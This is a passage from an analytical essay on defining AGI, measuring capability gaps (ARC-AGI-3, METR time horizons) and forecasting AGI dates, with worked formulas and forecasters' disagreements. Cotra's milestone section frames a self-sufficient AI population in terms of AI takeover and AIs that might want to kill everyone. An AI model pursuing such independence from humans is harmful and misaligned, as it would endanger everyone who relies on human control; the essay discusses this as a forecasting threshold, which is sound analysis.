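Hendrycks and colleagues leave it unclear whether notes count as memory. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an AI agent that plays unfamiliar games and saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. The files survive when the model's working memory fills up and starts afresh. The model doesn't train on the test games. Burnell and colleagues take a clearer position. They care what a system accomplishes rather than how, and want to test it together with its built-in tools, so they would presumably give the agent credit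 for remembering. Hendrycks and colleagues might call the files another contortion, yet such an agent could surely recall yesterday's grocery list, which is one of their own test questions. Whether the best systems of 2026 still score zero on memory storage may depend as much on how this question is settled as on any experiment.

(Burnell and colleagues see the awkward side of their own answer. Counting the tools is a bit like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent on being handed a calculator.)

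Both frameworks rely on tests that psychologists developed for people. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out, these tests don't automatically measure the same thing in a machine. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that ranking language models by their scores on psychological tests designed for humans didn't reproduce their ranking by behaviour on matching tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. Attitudes differ from abilities, so this result may not apply to tests of ability. A model that solves an algebra problem has directly shown that it can, but it's less clear that a high score for, say, theory of mind predicts how a model will handle an angry customer.

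### Milestones in place of "AGI"

In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay for the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra (2026) tries to avoid the term "AGI". She studies whether AI could take over the world, and wanted a milestone that bears directly on that question. She proposes a "completely self-sufficient AI population", which is a set of AI systems, plus the chips, power stations, factories and robots that sustain them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

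This is a very high bar, because the AIs would have to repair the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and find new materials when the old ones ran short. AIs that wanted to kill everyone would have to meet it first, or they would not survive either.

Cotra's milestone requires AI to do the work, not just be capable of it. If AI could run power stations but people still ran all of them, the AI population wouldn't be self-sufficient. Cotra considers this requirement an advantage, because AI companies and chipmakers will probably race to automate their own work once they can, and anyone who doubts that has a disagreement about the future that should be made explicit. Phrases like "virtually all cognitive tasks" tend to hide such disagreements because people interpret them differently.

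Cotra also gives dates, forecasting in the January 2026 essay that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten. Many people who say that AGI is already here would find that forecast absurd, which Cotra welcomes as a sign that the milestone works as intended.

A milestone this late is less useful to anyone who has to act before it arrives. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra suggested weaker versions that are likely to matter more for policy, such as how many people a given population of AIs needs to keep it going, and how much those people have to know. Todd similarly lists separate milestones for AI that can automate coding, AI research, most remote work, scientific research, and the production of its own chips and power. Unlike the AGI score, each milestone on the list describes a change that people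 would want to prepare for. But the list doesn't include a scale for measuring progress, so knowing that AI can't yet automate chipmaking doesn't show whether it's close to doing so.

### How quickly a gap can close

If measured gaps are to replace dates, they should at least give some warning before they close. The best-documented case, ARC-AGI-3, isn't encouraging. It is a collection of simple turn-based games without instructions, made by the foundation ARC Prize. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and reach it. ARC Prize tried the games on roughly 500 members of the public, and people can solve all of them.

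When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%. At the start of May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and in November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100%.

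Those last two figures come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the older parts of a long game. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 scored 70.3%. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes the GPT-6.2 figure from ARC Prize.

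The setup greatly affected Astra's score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort on the standard setup. TNW also corrected its own comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% of the earlier GPT-5.6, because the two scores came from different setups. On the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a huge gain for one generation of models.

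In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that GPT-5.6 had lacked only the means to show its ability, since letting the model keep its reasoning and compress its history had tripled its score. ARC Prize now reports results for both the standard setup and OpenAI's, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard one. GPT-6.2 still has a gap of about 30 points on the standard setup and none on OpenAI's. If Burnell and colleagues are right that evaluators should test whole systems, the score on OpenAI's setup is the better guide to what a customer gets.

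Either way, a score of 0.43% in May was of very little use for predicting what would happen by September. One reason may be that, as ARC Prize found, a leading model makes almost no progress in a game until it understands the rules, and then generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A model that is close to understanding the rules therefore scores much the same as one that is far from it.

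Closing the gap didn't make it any clearer that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove it, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It is already considering what its next test should cover, and one candidate is AI that improves itself. A series of tests like this shows that AI keeps improving, but it can't show how far AI still is from AGI, because nobody knows how many more tests there will be.

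A single score can also hide how unreliable a model is. Burnell and colleagues warn that a system can get very different results when it repeats a task, particularly a complex one with many steps.

Small lapses add up in real work. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only 22% of the time. This overstates the problem, because good agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it helps explain how a model can do superb mathematics and still be a poor choice to run a small business unattended. The size of a measured gap therefore depends on how reliable a system has to be before it counts as having an ability.

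### Did AGI arrive in September 2026?

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra gave people a chance to see whether measuring what systems still lack settles arguments about AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived." Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

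Claims that AI had already reached AGI had been circulating all year. The policy writer Dean Ball had said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition, and in February a commentary in *Nature* argued that current AI already qualifies. Todd and Cotra disagreed. Cotra's counterexample was that Opus 4.5 couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. Todd's list of things AI couldn't do included organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom and learning from experience over more than about a week.

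The AGI Society, an association of AGI researchers, compared Astra with the tests that people have proposed for AGI, from Alan Turing's imitation game onward. Astra had solved 97.6% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on computer use, 57.9% on a test of terminal work and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Nobody had directly tested it on other abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence.

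The society also warned against adding up what different systems can do. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it.

None of this produced a verdict, and the society says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. The answer depended on the standard, and some standards produced no answer. ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone but declined to call it AGI. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. In an article on Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, EconoTimes (2026) noted that the company had reported no result for the model on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

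Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining that there was "no evidence and no definitions". He then used a list of ten tasks drawn up with Miles Brundage, of which an AI has to manage at least eight. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accused Marcus of moving the goalposts, because he had helped write the Hendrycks definition a year earlier and some of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. The complaint is partly fair. But lists of gaps haven't replaced the old dispute about definitions, since even a co-author of the most explicit one used a different list in this argument.

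A more basic doubt is whether any such list tracks what matters. David Rein of the evaluator METR told Science News in early 2025 that the benchmarks companies usually report "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they are reasonable for comparing models with each other (*As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*). METR instead measures the length of task a model can finish, which is also used directly in forecasts of AGI's arrival date.

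Those who favour measuring gaps can reply that people can still check an imperfect list. Khoja and Hiscott claim only that a precise definition lets people argue about the same thing, not that everyone else already has theirs in mind. Hendrycks and colleagues expect other people to grade systems for themselves. Readers who dislike their weights can change them, whereas Huang's statement contains nothing that readers could recalculate.

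Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize predicted that AI would remain less efficient than people, needing many more moves even when it solved a game. On the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize published the figure and said that its hypothesis had failed. Testing the prediction took about six months, far less time than it would take to check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035.

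All this supports measuring gaps, but it is a poor reason to stop forecasting when AGI will arrive. Measuring a gap shows where AI stands on the day of the test. Someone deciding whether to begin a ten-year training programme also needs to know how soon the gap will close, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores from May would have been a poor basis for guessing that.

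## The case for forecasting dates, and how it is done

When the date in a forecast arrives, anyone can check how far off the forecast was. In January 2026, the best AI could complete software tasks that take a human expert about five hours, succeeding about half the time. Ajeya Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March, Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast already much too conservative. Someone who had said in January only that AI couldn't manage month-long software projects could have repeated the claim in March without learning anything from the new result.

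Forecasts without numbers are harder to score. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra went back to ten qualitative forecasts from the same January post. One was that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. After AI proved dozens of obscure theorems, she thought at first that this forecast had clearly failed, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a much bigger prediction at all, restates it precisely enough that events could prove it true or false, and puts its chance of coming true at around 6%.

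Naming a date also brings assumptions into the open. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is worth working through a specific story even if that story is unlikely. A mathematical model exposes even more, because other people can inspect the equations and change the inputs. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt the model behind *AI 2027*, its forecasters found that they had unknowingly assumed in the old version that research never gets harder. Under the old equations, if AI doubled the speed of research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast for ever. A hunch that AGI will arrive in 2028 could rest on the same mistake, which would be harder to find without equations to check.

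Forecasters can also revise a date quickly. The AI Futures Project plans to update its forecasts every quarter, while the AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues soon fell out of date.

Some plans need a date, such as the large funding decisions that Shulman described and the design of new AI tests. If AI can handle tasks ten times as long each year and a new set of tests takes a year to build, its designers have to aim for tasks ten times as long as today's models can manage, or the tests will be too easy by the time they are ready. So even people who would rather measure gaps than predict dates have to forecast the pace of progress when they design tests.

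These arguments are strongest for forecasts that come due soon. Nobody can score a forecast for 2045 before then unless it also implies something about earlier years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) say they worked hard to fill the AI 2027 scenario with concrete, falsifiable predictions. Comparing those predictions with what happened gave them one more way to estimate when AGI will arrive.

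### METR's time horizon

The quantity that Cotra forecast is the "time horizon", which METR introduced in 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and records how long they take. (For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.) It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time:

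chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours. People often misread it as the time an AI can work alone, but agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. People also misread the 50% success rate, which is an average across tasks of that length rather than the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's horizon, for example, was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had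 mixed results on the rest.

An AI with an eight-hour horizon also could not replace a professional for a day. METR's testers know little about the project beforehand, so they are more like new hires or freelancers than experienced staff. The tasks are also tidy, with success criteria a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse on messier ones.

The measure became popular with forecasters because it seemed to follow a steady trend. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. If that continued, in under five years AI agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's expanded set of tasks, reported that recent growth was faster, at about tenfold a year (a doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about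 threefold a year before 2024.

As the horizon grew, it became harder to measure. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every four months, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take more than 14 months. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the time horizon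 for checkable coding tasks could keep rising while AI lags in the judgement that research requires.

The horizon also depends a lot on the choice of tasks. In early 2026 Redwood Research estimated that it was around 20 times longer on tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, it seemed two or three times shorter than on METR's. The same AI could therefore have horizons that differ by a factor of 40 to 60. If the horizon doubles every four months, that difference equals nearly two years of progress.

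### From a gap to a date

The AI Futures Project forecasts milestones instead of forecasting "AGI" directly. The first is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The model measures how far the best AI is from this milestone in "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI, adjusted for software that gets more out of the same chips.

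The model therefore begins with a capability gap, as do other well-known models. Cotra's 2020 report estimated how much compute it would take to train something like a human brain and compared this with the likely growth of computing power, which gave a median of 2050. Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model* divides AI research into many tasks and estimates how much more effective compute it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all. A METR researcher has also published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

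At first, the AI Futures Project used the time horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. Its forecasters extrapolated METR's trend until it reached a task length that seemed long enough. They then allowed for possible limits on chips, investment and recruitment, which would slow the trend, and for AI speeding up AI research, which would accelerate it. Finally, they ran many simulations with different inputs to get a spread of dates.

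By August 2026 the forecasters thought this method had two huge weaknesses. One was that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough or whether it would have to be 100 years. Those differ by a factor of 1,200, or just over ten doublings, which would take almost three and a half years at four months each. The forecasters weren't even sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

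They also disagreed about the shape of the trend. If AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of any length, its horizon will be infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so each doubling would have to be quicker than the last. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, when steady doubling would have made it only about a thousand times longer. Yet the first three doublings would take 4, 3.6 and 3.2 months, which is very hard to tell from a steady pace when the measurements are so noisy. With Kokotajlo's inputs in December 2025, switching to steady doubling delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. With steady doubling at the recent pace of every four months, the date was 2030.

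The AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one of which uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much the company would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder.

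Revenue is easy to measure, but a company can earn more by raising its margins or using more of its chips to serve customers. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog were skeptical, and one pointed out that much of the industry's revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and deals that suppliers had financed, and that revenue could keep growing even if AI stopped improving.

The forecasters gave most weight to the other new method, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. They thought the uplift an Automated Coder would provide was much clearer than the time horizon it would have.

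All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. I am less encouraged, if only because the same people chose the inputs for all three.

They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before choosing his uplift inputs.

### A worked example

That simple model is easy to reproduce. An uplift of 1 means that AI provides no help, so the gain from AI is uplift minus one. The model assumes that this gain doubles at a constant rate until it is large enough for an Automated Coder:

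months remaining = doubling time × log2((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in mid-August, Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift was 2x, that the gain (the uplift minus 1) was doubling every 5 months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20x. The gain therefore has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes log2(19), or about 4.2, doublings, which is 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

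| Present uplift | Doubling time (months) | Target uplift | Months remaining | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |
| 4x | 5 | 20x | 13 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The present uplift matters most because the evidence for it is poor. The lowest figure, 1.04x, comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x. METR thought its results were too low, since people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took. The 4x figure is the average answer in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, who may well have overestimated how much AI helped. Changing the uplift from 1.04x to 4x moves the forecast date by 31 months.

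The forecast depends much less on the target than on the doubling time. Raising the target from 20x to 32x adds less than one doubling, but the whole wait is proportional to the doubling time. If the gain took 10 months to double instead of 5, the Automated Coder would be 42 months away.

The doubling time comes partly from Anthropic's surveys. Reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and doubled about every two months. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a different kind of average. The later survey also concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought progress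 was slower.

If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of present uplift is too high. For example, if the true gain is a third of what they report, a reported uplift of 4x (a gain of 3) means a real uplift of 2x (a gain of 1). But if the real uplift is only 1.04x, the surveys are so far off that there seems little reason to trust the doubling time derived from them.

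The full model also allows the doubling time to shrink as AI automates more of the work, and it includes changes in the growth of compute and research staff. The forecasters then adjust its results by judgement. In August, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had a median of January 2029.

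### How the forecasters' dates moved

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. That year was about Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing, but his median had moved later by publication. Most of the team still considered 2027 close to the most likely year.

The rebuilt model of December 2025 pushed the dates back. With Lifland's inputs, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding, including the correction for research getting harder and a bug fix. Slower growth in compute and staff, the addition of the computing power that experiments need, and new estimates for other inputs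 each added about a year.

The *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and the *Independent* made the change look bigger than it was by comparing the forecasters' old modes with their new medians, according to a clarification from the forecasters that Longterm Wiki summarises.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. These are the medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
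|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* gives the reasons for the first of these moves. Time horizons had kept growing fast with new models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months. The August changes were smaller and came with the switch to uplift and revenue.

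By November the August forecasts were out of date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had found that progress at the company was much faster than before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI had sped up overall progress to about 1.7 times its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4%.

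The forecasters now all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish forecaster, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Most of their simple extrapolations now give the second half of 2027, though one based on self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.

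*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that they updated too quickly. METR's report is evidence that AI is automating AI research, but people who forecast later dates often accept that this could happen. They doubt that automating AI research would soon lead to AI that matches top experts in everything else, since that may require data from outside AI research. The forecast is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

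Frequent changes to a forecast date raise fair doubts about its usefulness. Between December and August, Kokotajlo's expected wait for an Automated Coder fell from nearly four years to 15 months, which would have upset any plan based on the first figure. But the evidence had changed too, and keeping the old date would have been worse. Because the forecasters had published probabilities, they could also see how badly their model had done and start looking for the cause.

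### Forecasts at full speed

Since August, the AI Futures Project has explicitly made its dates conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so it isn't predicting the effect of regulation or a pause. Before then, the forecasters' documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters were assuming that they didn't.

The condition affects how the forecast should be read. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2027 if development continues at full speed, but also sees a 20% chance that governments will halt development before AI gets there. If the two are independent, the overall chance of reaching the milestone by then is 40%, so anyone who reads the 50% as a prediction of what will happen overestimates it.

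A forecast that assumes no intervention is more useful to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it describes what would happen if the government did nothing. But it is harder to score, because if governments act on it and the milestone doesn't arrive, nobody will know whether the milestone would have arrived otherwise.

### Is the date just the gap in another form?

People who want to measure gaps can fairly say that these forecasts partly support their view, because each of the three methods needs a present level, a required level and a rate of growth, and the first two define a gap. In the worked example, the biggest source of uncertainty was how much AI helps engineers today, so a better study of that would improve the forecast more than further argument about 2028.

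Forecasters also have to measure the right gap. A reader of the August update objected that a speed-up, however large, doesn't show that AI can work without people. For example, if AI did 95% of the coding instantly and people still had to do the other 5%, the work would go 20 times as fast. That speed-up is Kokotajlo's target for an Automated Coder, but a company still couldn't finish anything without its engineers. The reply was that AI is continuously taking over more of the work, so the speed-up is a reasonable "proxy for how close they are" to doing all of it. That's plausible, but the last 5% could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests.

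Still, measuring how far current systems are from AGI isn't enough to predict when it will arrive. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and have seen much the same evidence, but in August their medians were more than two years apart. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland guessed that their biggest difference outside the model was a "pure vibes-level" one about how soon progress in coding agents would lead to full automation. A more accurate test of today's AI might not resolve that disagreement, because it is about pace.

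Trying to forecast a date can also improve how we measure the gap between current systems and AGI. METR could report longer and longer time horizons without having to say how long would be long enough. The AI Futures Project had to choose a length to get a date, couldn't do so with any confidence, and looked for a better measure.

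## Why some expect AGI within years and others in decades

In November 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared forecasts on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil, formerly at Epoch AI and now at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median forecast for full automation. But Patel found that they agreed on a lot more than he had expected (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

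Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most about a "software-only singularity". In this feedback loop, AI finds better ways to use a fixed supply of chips and data, the improved AI finds still better ones, and the loop runs long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Medians make that difference look larger than it is. Suppose the loop would bring AGI by 2029, and that without it AGI would arrive in the following decades. Anyone who gives the loop more than a 50% chance has a median before 2030, whatever they think about the slower route. For someone who gives it a 15% chance, the median depends almost entirely on the slower route. So two people's medians can be more than a decade apart even if both take seriously the chance that AGI arrives within three years.

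### What current systems lack

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later worked on Tesla's self-driving software, told Patel that AI agents able to work like an employee were about ten years away. The industry had called 2025 the year of agents, but Karpathy preferred "the decade of agents". Agents at the time were bad at using computers and didn't remember what people told them. Karpathy thought these problems were solvable but hard. His ten-year estimate was an intuition based on long experience of how slowly such problems are solved.

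Patel had described the memory problem in an essay that June. A new employee is not much use at first but improves over months by noticing mistakes and picking up how the organisation works. Patel compared working with a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students, each of whom plays once and leaves. The teacher can only write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next student. Nobody would learn the saxophone that way, however good the notes were. (This is the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI score from Hendrycks and colleagues.)

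Erdil's earlier forecast also relied on abilities that AI lacked. In April 2025, his median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. He argued that AI had gained its major abilities, such as language and reasoning, only as companies multiplied the computing power behind it many times over. Remote work needs several more abilities, including staying on track through a long project, and companies can't keep increasing their spending at the same rate for long.

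Kokotajlo doesn't deny that current systems have these weaknesses, but he expects AI to automate AI research first, after which limitations such as the need for enormous amounts of data will "melt away relatively quickly". This assumes AI can do the research while it still has these weaknesses. If good research depends on months of accumulated experience, AI can't automate it until somebody solves the memory problem or written notes prove to be a good enough substitute.

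Some of the sceptics have since changed their views. In February 2026 Karpathy said that coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically have since, which resolves part of his complaint about agents but not the part about learning. Erdil's median has moved from 2045 to 2040, and the shift is larger if "full automation" covers more than remote work. The wait he expects has fallen from about 20 years to about 14, although only 19 months have passed. He also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Long games require a player to learn from many hours of experience, so if Erdil is right about games, the gap Patel described may already be shrinking.

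### Evidence that progress has sped up

People who expect AGI soon usually start from trends. In August 2025, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt calculated that METR's time horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought progress might be even faster, with an eight-hour horizon possible by that summer. The post concluded that AI was improving somewhat faster than before, but without very large jumps.

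Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates the acceleration to around the arrival of reasoning models. Companies were also making heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. But Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. It suggested that recent training hadn't focused on that kind of work. If so, progress may have sped up mainly on the kinds of tasks companies train for.

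METR's assessment of Anthropic is stronger evidence because METR had inside access to the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked there for eleven weeks, at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

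METR's main estimate of the acceleration in AI progress uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain this, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

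The 95% interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations for this drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work.

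Taken alone, the scores of Anthropic's public models could fit a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule this out. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay replotted the scores and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fits them quite well.

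A one-time jump in progress and a faster pace imply very different dates for AGI. If AGI were ten years away at the old pace, a jump worth six months of progress would leave nine and a half years. Progress at 1.63 times the old pace would leave just over six, provided that the faster pace continued and applied to everything still missing.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore have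 to trust METR on one of the most important points. They have some reason to, since METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What a doubling would require

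If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, though she hadn't seen the unredacted report.

A model's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose these two had been contributing equally to progress. If only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 3 + 1 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these are equally important, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times as much labour. Under these assumptions,

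labour speed-up = (2 × overall speed-up − 1)²

The table applies the formula to several figures for the speed-up, on the assumption that AI caused all of it.

| Overall progress | Improvement of algorithms | Researchers' work |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 1.7x | 2.4x | 5.8x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

Cotra put the labour speed-up at 4x to 9x when progress first doubled. She raised this to perhaps 10x for today, because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff had reported about 12x in informal polls, which seems to support her figure. But squaring magnifies every error, so the range that METR considered unsurprising, 1.3x to 3x, is compatible with researchers working 2.6 to 25 times as fast.

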